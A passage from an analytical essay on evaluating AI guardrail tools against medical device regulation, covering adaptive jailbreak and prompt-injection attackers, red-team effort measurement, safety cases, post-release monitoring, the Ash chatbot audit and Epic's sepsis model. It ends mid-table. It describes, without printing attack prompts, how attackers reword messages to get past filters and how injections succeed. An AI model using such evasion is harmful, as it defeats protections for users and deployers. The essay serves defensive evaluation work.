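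Researchers therefore have to use stand-in measures, such as the number of harmful answers delivered. Such measures can improve while people's outcomes get worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those on placebo. A guardrail tool could similarly reduce harmful answers while driving distressed users away from a chatbot that would have sent them to a hotline. A sensible trial would also count hotline referrals, abandoned conversations and complaints, and later ask some users whether they found help.

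Random assignment also raises an ethical problem, because one group goes without the tool. This is most troubling if there is good reason to think that the tool prevents serious harm. But if the host model already refuses most harmful requests, nobody may know whether the tool does more good than harm, and a trial is a fair way to find out. The comparison group can also have some protection. In the copied-video experiment it kept the older filter, and a chatbot deployer could keep its existing safeguards for everyone, compare two alarm thresholds, or leave suicide and other emergencies out of the experiment. It would also be strange to reject experiments for safety while accepting those that some chatbot makers already run on their users for commercial reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, describes a chatbot maker that randomly assigns users to test how every model update affects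 engagement.

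## What is a test result worth when attackers adapt?

People who want to get past a guardrail tool can read about how it works, try a message, and reword it if the tool blocks it. A disease can't do any of this, which is probably the best reason to doubt the comparison with medical tests. The objection goes as follows:

1. A disease does not change in response to the test for it.
2. People who try to get past a filter do respond to the filter.
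3. So a detection rate measured on fixed items does not predict the rate against these people.

### Diseases change too

Testing can favour the strains of a disease that it misses, even though diseases don't evade tests deliberately. In 2006, Swedish researchers discovered a variant of chlamydia that lacked the piece of DNA that two widely used tests detected. Infected people tested negative and went untreated, and the variant became much more common in the counties that used those tests.

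Viruses also mutate for reasons unrelated to testing. In September 2021, the FDA began requiring makers of authorised COVID-19 tests to evaluate how mutations affected their products and to update their labels. The United States confirmed its first omicron case on December 1. The FDA's *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Mutations* page lists the tests the agency then expected to fail. One, from Tide Laboratories, targeted a single section of the virus's genome, from which omicron had lost nine genetic letters. The company modified the test, and the FDA reissued its authorisation on December 22.

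COVID tests that look for several sections of the virus's genome were usually less affected by mutations. But both targets of Applied DNA Sciences' two-target test were in parts of the same gene that had mutated in omicron. The FDA expected both to fail, and the company stopped selling the test. Yang's two AI judges similarly missed some of the same cases.

The FDA could act quickly because laboratories publish the genetic sequences of new variants. A test maker can compare a sequence with its test's targets on a computer before it has any patient samples. Attackers, however, often keep successful prompts secret and can tailor them to one product. Regulators can therefore learn from COVID-19 testing how to treat accuracy as temporary, but not how to keep up with attacks that nobody has disclosed.

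### Many users are not attackers

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually has no reason to evade a guardrail, and neither does an employee who pastes a customer's record into a prompt by mistake. Such uses are common. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that more than one in three people in the UK have turned to AI for emotional support or social contact. For a tool that serves these users, the objection that attackers adapt has little force, and a detection rate from realistic traffic is the right evidence.

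The line between attackers and ordinary users is not always sharp. The word "unalive" spread partly because people on social media wanted to discuss suicide without triggering moderation. An employee whose harmless messages keep getting blocked may also learn to work around the tool. A vendor should therefore specify in its intended-use statement whether the tool is meant to stop people who are trying to get past it. Vendors of jailbreak and prompt injection detectors have little choice but to say yes, because those tools exist to stop attackers.

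### What a fixed test can still show

Safeguards tend to do worse once attackers can adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests understated attackers' success by 15.8 percentage points on average. The fixed tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so the real difference may be smaller.

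Some defences keep much of their effectiveness when attackers adapt. The method that He and colleagues developed held the success rate below 10% for each of six kinds of adaptive attack. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) retested its guard for AI agents after letting the attacker revise each attack up to three times. The guard still cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%. In its weakest category, it cut the rate only from 53.3% to 43.3%, which a single average would have hidden.

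In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defence that stopped 94% of fixed attacks did only modestly worse against adaptive ones. One type of attack failed in all 30 scenarios, but by the rule of three its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. No attack got past the system's proved limit on what an attacker can make it authorise. A proof like this holds however skilled the attacker is, but only for the property proved.

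All three teams were testing their own defences, and a failed attack may reflect the attacker's weakness more than the defence's strength. A successful attack is much better evidence about the defence. This makes fixed tests useful for ruling tools out, since a tool that misses well-known attacks will probably miss new ones too. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), adapting the attacks raised their success rate by only 8.3 percentage points, so much of the danger existed without adaptation. A buyer can reject a tool that does badly on a cheap fixed test, but a good score doesn't show that the tool will withstand a determined attacker.

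### What device regulators ask about hackers

Medical regulation treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity problem rather than an accuracy problem. Since March 2023, the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* has required makers of internet-connected devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. They must also supply a list of the device's software components and issue regular security updates, with faster ones for critical flaws.

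The FDA says in its guidance on cybersecurity that nobody can work out the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. Instead, it tells makers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It says they should submit reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and state the testers' expertise and independence and the test's scope, duration and methods. If a tester breaks in, the FDA expects real attackers to find it easier to do so over the device's lifetime. It also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example once a year, because protections can weaken as new attack methods appear.

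A guardrail vendor could adopt this reporting format almost unchanged, though a year is a long time between tests for a tool that people attack every day. The FDA has much less experience with real attackers. Its *Cybersecurity* page lists alerts from 2013 to 2025, and the agency doesn't know of anyone purposely targeting a device in clinical use in any of those cases. The maker of an insulin pump can also test how well it delivers insulin separately from its security, but a jailbreak detector's main purpose is to deal with attackers, so its vendor can't separate accuracy from security in the same way.

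### Measuring the attacker's effort

A detection rate against adaptive attackers depends on when the tester stops. The same tool might block every attack in the first hour and let one through by the end of the week. A claim about attackers therefore needs to state the date of the test, the attackers' skill, time and access, and the effort they needed to succeed. An invented example might read: "In October 2026, five professional testers each spent 40 hours attacking version 4.2 around a named host model. They could see the tool's verdicts but not its weights. Two succeeded, after 11 and 29 hours."

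An attacker who can download a tool can practise against it in private for as long as he likes. Downloadable weights therefore help attackers as well as independent testers. A vendor that has not tested its tool against adaptive attackers can still make a narrower claim. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), for example, claims only that its method detects "new, non-adaptive unsafe inputs", and explicitly does not claim robustness against attackers who know about it.

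Measuring the effort an attack takes can reveal differences that a pass-or-fail result would hide. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. These were the developers' own safeguards, not add-on tools, and AISI notes that the time required is rising only for certain models and kinds of request. Such figures can also go out of date suddenly. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack technique, and expert hours are a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength when the attack can be automated.

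The average number of attempts an attack takes can also mislead, because it leaves out attacks that failed within the test's limit. AgentRedBench reports that successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average. But the tests covered 1,720 combinations of eight models and 215 scenarios, and only 1,017 attacks succeeded within the five attempts allowed. The other 703 might have succeeded on the sixth attempt or only after thousands. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study, and they solve it by reporting the share who have died by each point in time. A vendor could similarly report what share of its testers had succeeded after one, ten and 100 hours.

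### From effort to risk

Knowing that an attack takes 11 hours doesn't tell a deployer whether 11 hours is enough to discourage anyone. One way to answer this is with a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence, as quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use and setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical AI developer:

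1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone would ask on the way to a particular large-scale harm.
2. A red team, people whom the developer pays to attack its safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many requests each member has fulfilled as the hours pass.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban. The developer adds this time whenever a red teamer would have been banned.
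4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.
5. A model turns this time into a yearly risk.

The model's main formula is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, *D* is the damage from one success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time *t*. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day. Without safeguards, he finishes *r* requests in r/Q days. With them, he reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, and by then he may have given up.

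Suppose that 20 people a year attempt some harm, and that an attempt takes 60 days with an unprotected AI model and has a 10% chance of success if completed. If 30% of them would persist for 60 days, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.6 a year. If safeguards add 120 days and only 5% would persist for the full 180, the expected number falls to 0.1. If it would be 0.05 without any AI model, the safeguards reduce the risk that the model adds from 0.55 to 0.05 successes a year.

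The result depends heavily on guesses about how long attackers will persist. If 15% of attackers would persist for 180 days, rather than 5%, the added risk would be 0.25, five times as high, and no red team could find out which figure is right. Clymer and colleagues take such figures from expert judgment and call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The FDA would presumably object to calculating the likelihood of deliberate harm at all. But a developer that decides its safeguards are good enough has already guessed how persistent attackers are, and the model at least makes that guess explicit so that others can dispute it.

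The model also assumes that attackers are novices with less than $30,000, that they work independently, and that they would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. It assumes that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The red teamers must be more skilled than the average novice, have at least the same resources, and gain nothing if the product launches. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose them so that errors overstate the risk.

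If someone publishes an easy way around the safeguards, the added 120 days disappear. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after such a publication, because each attempt was slow. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the scheme would not work for harms that take only a few requests. For example, a single successful prompt injection could send a company's bank details to a thief in seconds.

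A guardrail vendor could not complete this safety case alone, because the deployer controls account bans and the host model and is more likely to know who its users are. The vendor could measure how much effort an attack on a named host model takes, with and without the guardrail. The deployer could then judge whether its likely attackers would give up.

### The antivirus model

Attackers have long been able to buy antivirus products and try new malware against them before releasing it. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), formed in 2008, brings antivirus companies together with the laboratories that test their products. eWeek reported that its first principles required testers to check that their samples were malicious and to keep their tests open and transparent. In 2010, AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing the whole product, as Prince reported in *AV Testing Body Approves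 New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*. Whole-product testing of a guardrail tool would mean testing it together with a host model.

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets expectations for both testers and vendors. A 2017 AMTSO draft also specifies what information they should give each other in public and private tests. AMTSO does not endorse particular tests, but it aims to track all significant current and upcoming ones, and it marks those run under its standard. Announcing a test in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to hide, somewhat as registering a clinical trial does.

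Antivirus laboratories publicly test competing products side by side and repeat the tests with recent malware. Device regulation has no real equivalent. The FDA normally reviews one maker's evidence about one product, so a hospital that wants to know which of five products is best has to find a comparison elsewhere. A guardrail buyer would probably learn more from a new comparison every few months than from a thorough file that a vendor compiled two years ago.

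But AMTSO can't keep a bad product off the market, and vendors sit on its board alongside testers. AMTSO presents this mix as protection against abuse of power, though it also lets companies help write the rules for testing their own products. The method would also be harder to apply to guardrails. Laboratories can collect malware from infected computers and run it to see what it does, but records of attacks on chatbots are mostly in deployers' private logs, and people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Testers would need deployers to share recent attacks, or would have to pay red teams to create new ones for every round.

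## What has to be watched after the tool is in use?

Tests before release may not reflect how people will use a tool. TORTUS is British software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinician's notes. Clinicians can type extra background into a text box, and a guardrail checks that text for instructions that would push the software beyond note-taking, such as a request for a diagnosis. Its maker, TORTUS AI, first tested the guardrail on simulated consultations that all included unsuitable instructions in the text box. On its own, the guardrail cut the share of notes containing unsupported statements that might affect a clinical decision from 56% to 42%. In 580 real consultations, it had no statistically significant effect.

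In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS AI's explanation is that real users rarely try to manipulate the software. Clinicians typed into the box in only 87 of the 580 consultations. Another safeguard, which removes statements the consultation doesn't support, worked in both settings.

The trial was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works with developers to find out how medical device rules apply to their AI products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) advises makers to plan monitoring while they are still designing the product, and to name the assumptions about users that their tests could not check.

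### A surveillance plan

British medical device rules already require makers to monitor their products after sale. But the MHRA points out that these rules assume problems will show up as distinct, detectable events. A guardrail tool can get worse without any such event, because a harmful message it misses is recorded like any other unflagged message. The monitoring plan therefore has to include a deliberate search for missed messages.

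The vendor can't do this alone, since it often never sees the traffic. One possible division of duties is this:

| Task | Deployer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Records each verdict, the settings and what happened next | Supplies a version number with every verdict |
| Review | Has people read samples of flagged and unflagged messages | Provides the labelling guide and compares results across customers |
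| Incidents | Helps the people affected and reports to the vendor | Investigates and warns other deployers |
| Changes | Reports a new host model, language or group of users | Tests each update and keeps the old version available |
| Withdrawal | Switches to a fallback | Withdraws a faulty version for every customer |

The log should contain the verdict, the risk score, the threshold, and the versions of the tool and the host model. It should also show whether a person reviewed the alarm, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer overturned the alarm. None of this requires keeping the message itself. For messages that people need to read, a deployer could copy TORTUS, which holds notes that fail its automatic quality checks for at most 14 days and deletes each one as soon as an administrator has reviewed it. But a complaint may then arrive after the evidence has been deleted.

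Reviewers should read random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages and report results separately for each language and important user group, because an acceptable average can hide a serious failure in one group. The Airlock examined this problem in DeepX AI, a tool that assesses possible skin cancers, because British image collections contain few images of patients with darker skin.

The reviewers also need watching, because people tend to check a system less carefully once they trust it. The MHRA suggests monitoring how long they spend on each case and how much they change. But if reviewers overturn fewer alarms than they did last year, they may be tired or the tool may have improved. A deployer could find out which by slipping some messages with known answers into the queue.

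A reasonable definition of a reportable incident would cover serious harm, or a near miss, after the tool failed to catch something its intended-use statement covers. It would also cover a block that kept someone from urgent help, a repeatable way to bypass the tool, and a fault that let messages through unchecked. Minor misses, such as a single insult that gets through, belong in the monthly statistics.

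European medical device law gives makers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, shortened to 10 days after a death and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Those limits are too long for a trick that gets past a guardrail and that people can copy from a web forum within an hour. A deployer that finds one might have to tell the vendor the same day, and the vendor might have to warn its other customers within the next day, without publishing the trick. Less urgent incidents could follow the medical timetable. If the product is a medical device, its maker also has to tell the regulator.

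The plan should also list the conditions for withdrawing the tool. These might include a confirmed bypass for a severe kind of harm, or a detection rate below the advertised figure on a fixed set of test messages. Withdrawal leaves the host model without the tool's protection, so the deployer needs a fallback, such as the previous version, a stricter threshold, human review or closing part of the product.

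A fallback can become unusable over time. Participants at a workshop described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* warned that hospitals may be unable to return to working without an AI system because their staffing and routines have changed around it. Sometimes a partial withdrawal is enough. NHS England's plan for an AI tool that summarises patients' notes allows the tool to be suspended locally or nationally, depending on whether the fix affects only some users or the whole system. A guardrail vendor could similarly withdraw support for Spanish while leaving the English filter running.

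### Why reviewers have to read unflagged messages

A deployer that reviews only flagged messages can learn how many of the flags were right, but it won't count the messages the tool should have flagged and didn't. The tool will therefore seem more sensitive than it is. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It also occurs when doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scans look abnormal, because nobody counts the cancers in patients whose scans looked normal.

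For example, reviewers might check every alarm from a guardrail tool and confirm 400 harmful messages, but check none of the million other messages that the tool let through. They would then know of no misses, and the detection rate would appear to be 100%.

They then read 3,000 of the million unflagged messages, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged messages, or 1,000, could still be harmful. The tool may have caught only 400 of 1,400 harmful messages, so its detection rate could be as low as 29%.

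To support a claim of at least 90%, the reviewers would have to show that the tool missed no more than about 44 harmful messages. They would need to read a random sample of about 67,500 messages and find no harmful ones, which would take almost 190 hours at ten seconds a message.

A targeted search can find misses with less reviewing. The deployer could run a different detector over the million messages, or look at those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose this search picks out 5,000 messages, and reviewers read 1,000 of them at random and find 20 harmful ones. The 5,000 then probably include about 100 misses, so the detection rate is probably no higher than 80%. The search can't show how much lower the rate is, because both detectors may have missed the same messages. Only the random sample can put a lower limit on the rate.

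Planted test messages can also show that a tool's performance has changed, for example if it caught 95 of 100 last month and catches only 70 of the same 100 now. But real users may write differently, so the results may not apply to their messages.

### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations*, a January 2026 audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, combined a targeted search with a random sample. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, ran the audit with researchers from Northwestern University and New York University. They took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. These users may differ from those who refused.

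Ash has two layers of protection. The company trained the conversational model on psychotherapy data to recognise a risk of suicide or self-harm and offer crisis resources. A separate classifier reads the user's messages but not the model's answers. Its fast first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model confirms or rejects the flag. If the flag is confirmed, the system shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the conversation more closely for up to five turns.

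The *Beyond Simulations* team searched for misses by having an AI judge read every conversation four times. The judge flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344, which contained the 80 known misses.

The clinicians didn't check the 456 cases the classifier flagged. If all of these were real, the classifier detected 456 of 536 cases, or 85%. The audit's random sample suggests a lower rate. It found 6 cases in 600 conversations, which would mean about 200 in the full 20,000. If the classifier missed 80 of those, it caught about 120, or 60%. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but even at the top of the sample's margin of error, about 430 cases, the detection rate would be about 81%, so many of the 456 were probably false alarms.

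Slingshot AI's main measure was how often a user at risk received crisis resources from neither layer. The team found three such conversations, all about self-harm without suicidal intent, and reported a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians had found no risk, which lowers the rate. The three failures are almost 4% of the 80 known misses.

The random sample contained no failures, so the team concludes that at most about 0.5% of all conversations end in one. But only about 1% of conversations involved a risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations could mean that about half of the users at risk got no crisis resources. The true share is probably much lower, but the sample included only six relevant cases, which is too few to confirm that.

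The team also ran four simulated tests on several models, including Ash's conversational model without its classifier or banner. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so those results could not separate good systems from mediocre ones. On another test, which used 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for six general models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the audit's, which measure whether users received crisis resources.

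Real users' messages could be harder to understand than the test prompts. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, which a tester would have been unlikely to think of. In this code, red meant "about to do it". The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

In the remaining simulated test, Ash gave direct answers to only 5% of the lowest-risk questions about suicide, such as how many people die by it each year in the United States. Three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them. The audit did not test for this. Redirecting the user may sometimes be wise, but a deployer that checks only for missed crises would not notice if its product had become too cautious.

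### Checking verdicts on messages nobody may read

An audit like this is impossible if the deployer has promised that nobody will read users' messages. In CorrectGuard (October 2026), Faulkner and colleagues tried to find a guardrail tool's mistakes anyway. They ran the tool on public messages with known labels, recorded which verdicts were right, and used these records to prepare a second model that estimates whether a given verdict is correct. A deployer can apply this second model to private messages without anyone reading them.

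A test of CorrectGuard imitated the move from public data to unfamiliar traffic by keeping one of 13 datasets out of training each time and testing on that one. The three guardrail tools were right about 58%, 68% and 69% of the time. The best version of CorrectGuard for each tool, which gave GPT-5.4 instructions and ten worked examples, correctly judged 84%, 79% and 83% of the tools' verdicts. The improvement was uneven, and for Qwen3Guard the best version did better than trusting every verdict on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

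Some smaller models in the study also output a probability that each verdict is right, which a deployer can use to rank the verdicts. A deployer that wanted at most 10% of its accepted verdicts to be wrong could accept 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guardrail tool. It could send the rest to a stronger automatic check, or ask selected users for permission to review their messages.

The probabilities are much less useful for estimating a tool's overall accuracy. Even in the best case, the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so a deployer can't average the scores and report the result as the guardrail's accuracy. Faulkner and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They tested only downloadable tools and public datasets, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on closed commercial tools and with real customers.

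Some customers may not want another AI model to read their messages either. For them, the team tried replacing each message with a string of 3,072 bits that preserves some of its meaning, with random errors added to protect privacy. This lost so much information that, with a 10% limit on errors, a deployer could keep fewer than 2% of the verdicts from two of the three tools.

An AI checker can also miss the same things as the tool it checks. NHS England tested its monitoring by adding an invented disease to synthetic patient notes, and the quality scores fell only after the testers also removed the symptoms and other clues from the notes. NHS England thinks that the summarising model had worked out enough from the context to carry on, and that the model judging the summaries didn't know the disease either. A new slang name for a drug could get past both a filter and its AI checker in much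 the same way.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Guardrail vendors need to update their tools often, but each update makes the original test results weaker evidence about the current product. Medical regulators face the same problem with AI devices. One answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker and the regulator agree in advance which updates the maker may release without a new review. The plan specifies the permitted changes, the tests each change must pass, the results that would block its release, and how to restore the previous version.

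British law did not provide for these plans while the Airlock's second phase was testing them. Draft regulations published in 2026 do, but only for devices that need approval from an outside body. Most guardrail tools are not medical devices, so a vendor would have to agree on the plan with its customers instead.

NHS England tested its plan on synthetic notes by replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its summarising tool. The summaries became more complete and more concise, but harder to read. Under the test criteria, no measure should become significantly worse, so on a strict reading the update failed. NHS England concluded that people have to judge what such a change means. That is sensible, but a plan protects customers very little if the maker can reinterpret a failed test afterwards. The plan should specify beforehand who decides and which losses are acceptable.

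For guardrail tools, a new threshold is the easiest change to agree on in advance. A vendor could publish the detection and false-alarm rates for thresholds between, say, 0.4 and 0.7, and let deployers choose any value in that range. Anything outside it would need new tests. A change in what happens after an alarm deserves more scrutiny, even if the software stays the same. The MHRA gives the example of no longer having a clinician confirm DeepX AI's results, which could change the device's risk. A deployer makes a similar change when it blocks messages automatically instead of sending alarms to reviewers.

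A retrained filter needs a broader check. The vendor could promise to release it only if it passes a private test set and its detection rate falls by no more than three percentage points in any category of harm. This rule would have caught the collapse in one of Llama Guard's categories between versions 2 and 4. Testers would also have to attack the new filter, because training that closes one gap may open another. The deployer could then run the old and new versions side by side, with only the old one able to block messages. TORTUS AI built a similar system, which tests different settings on real consultations without storing the consultations or affecting the notes clinicians receive.

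The Airlock produced less agreement about replacing a large underlying model. NHS England's plan allows it, and treats a switch within one family of models as less risky than a switch to another company's model. Most participants in the MHRA workshop thought that even a new version of the same model would usually fall outside such a plan. They were less concerned about small changes to a model's instructions, as long as the maker documents them and performance stays within agreed limits. But small changes need testing too, because in NHS England's tests, adding a few sentences telling the model to write as a senior consultant made the summaries measurably more complete.

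The host model raises a further difficulty because it isn't part of the vendor's product. The workshop participants thought a change plan should cover the product and leave changes in its surroundings to monitoring and local management. By that reasoning, the deployer should be responsible for a new host model and would tell the vendor, repeat the comparison of harmful answers with and without the guardrail, and run a silent trial before relying on the old results. The vendor could make this easier by supplying the test messages and scoring software.

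The limits in a plan also have to reflect changes that matter in practice. With millions of messages, a statistical test can detect a change in the false-alarm rate that no user would notice. Missed crises, however, may be so rare that a doubling goes undetected. A fixed minimum can also hide unstable performance. Octopath, a cancer-detection tool in the Airlock, had a sensitivity of about 91%, above the example minimum of 90%, but its results varied noticeably from week to week.

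Small permitted changes can also add up. If a plan allows each monthly update to lower the detection rate by one percentage point, the rate could fall 12 points in a year without violating the plan. The vendor should therefore compare every update with the version it originally tested as well as the previous one.

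## How well has this system worked in medicine?

The regulators' questions are worth copying only if they lead to good evidence in practice. We can check this in the United States, where the FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and researchers have compared that list with records of trials, recalls and reported problems.

### Clearance by likeness

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, called the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that its own device is safe and effective. For example, a company with new software that marks possible tumours on chest scans could compare it with older software that does the same job. The FDA requires some testing, but the route does not require prospective tests on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in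 *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

The older software may itself have won clearance by comparison with something older. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. The De Novo route, for new kinds of device, requires the maker to demonstrate that the device is safe and effective without relying on comparison with an older one.

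The 510(k) route saves makers from repeating work that others have done, which is sensible if the new device behaves like the earlier one. With AI, it is hard to judge from a description whether two products behave alike. For example, Llama Guard's performance in one category collapsed between versions 2 and 4.

### How many devices have clinical studies?

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public records of 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024. About half of the records reported a clinical performance study, a quarter indicated that the maker had done none, and the rest had no information either way. Most of the studies used existing patient data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

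Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence on all 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 5, 2025. They followed the links to registered trials in the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature by product and company name. They found registered trials for 34 devices, of which 12 had posted results. Only three trials had a main measure that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for these outcomes.

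The figure of three is probably somewhat low, because the search could miss a trial that the FDA's summary did not link to. It also reflects a demanding standard. European guidance accepts accurate information as the benefit of much diagnostic software, so a good accuracy study may be all the evidence a regulator wants for a scan reader. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that missing publications don't prove that the FDA's review was lax, since the agency also monitors devices in ways the public can't see. But hospitals can't use unpublished evidence to choose between products. Roughly half of these devices have some public evidence of clinical validity, and almost none have public outcome evidence.

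### Recalls and missing reports

In November 2024, Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. More than half of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, but only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

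Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link. They followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which makers had recalled, after a median of 458 days. The raw difference was large:

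| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for other characteristics. Devices whose records didn't mention a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one, and the interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Hardware may be part of the explanation. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that are software alone, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware. Skipping validation may well lead to more recalls, but these two studies don't establish that it does. The low recall rate for pure software is the more relevant one for guardrail tools.

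Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems reported by makers and users, along with makers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Only 52 of the 903 devices had a matching report in MAUDE, and 826 had nothing in either source. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices, or about half. Matching by name may have missed some reports, and makers may have found some faults themselves. Even so, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a product works, because a doctor who relies on software that misses a tumour may never learn of the mistake.

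### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The alert resembles a guardrail tool in that an outside company makes it, the customer sets the threshold, the event it looks for is fairly rare, and its workings are proprietary. Epic does not seem to have taken this version through FDA review, so the case is better evidence of what happens without a regulator's check than of how good the check is.

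Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored patients every 15 minutes. The team identified sepsis cases using federal surveillance criteria and a combination of diagnosis codes and signs of organ trouble. By that standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

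The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

The team also asked what the alert added to ordinary care. The alert caught 843 cases, but only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. The other 660 cases are like harmful requests that a guardrail tool flags but the host model would have refused anyway.

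Epic's figures and Michigan's differ mainly because they rest on different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. One of its inputs was antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. Singh objected that Epic's definition didn't match what hospitals and patients need to know, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

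Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ordinary ward staff, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also pointed out that the alert would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That last point is fair, but the complaint about the threshold is weaker. The AUC covers every threshold, and a higher one would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases that the model already missed.

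Later tests mostly support the Michigan result. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco et al., 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model at 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Results for Epic's other models were mixed, and a hospital with only Epic's figures could not have known which ones to trust. Its patient deterioration index scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported, while its end-of-life model scored 0.76 against Epic's 0.89.

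Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new type of model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently in the background.

| Version | Who measured it | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
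|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 | Not given |
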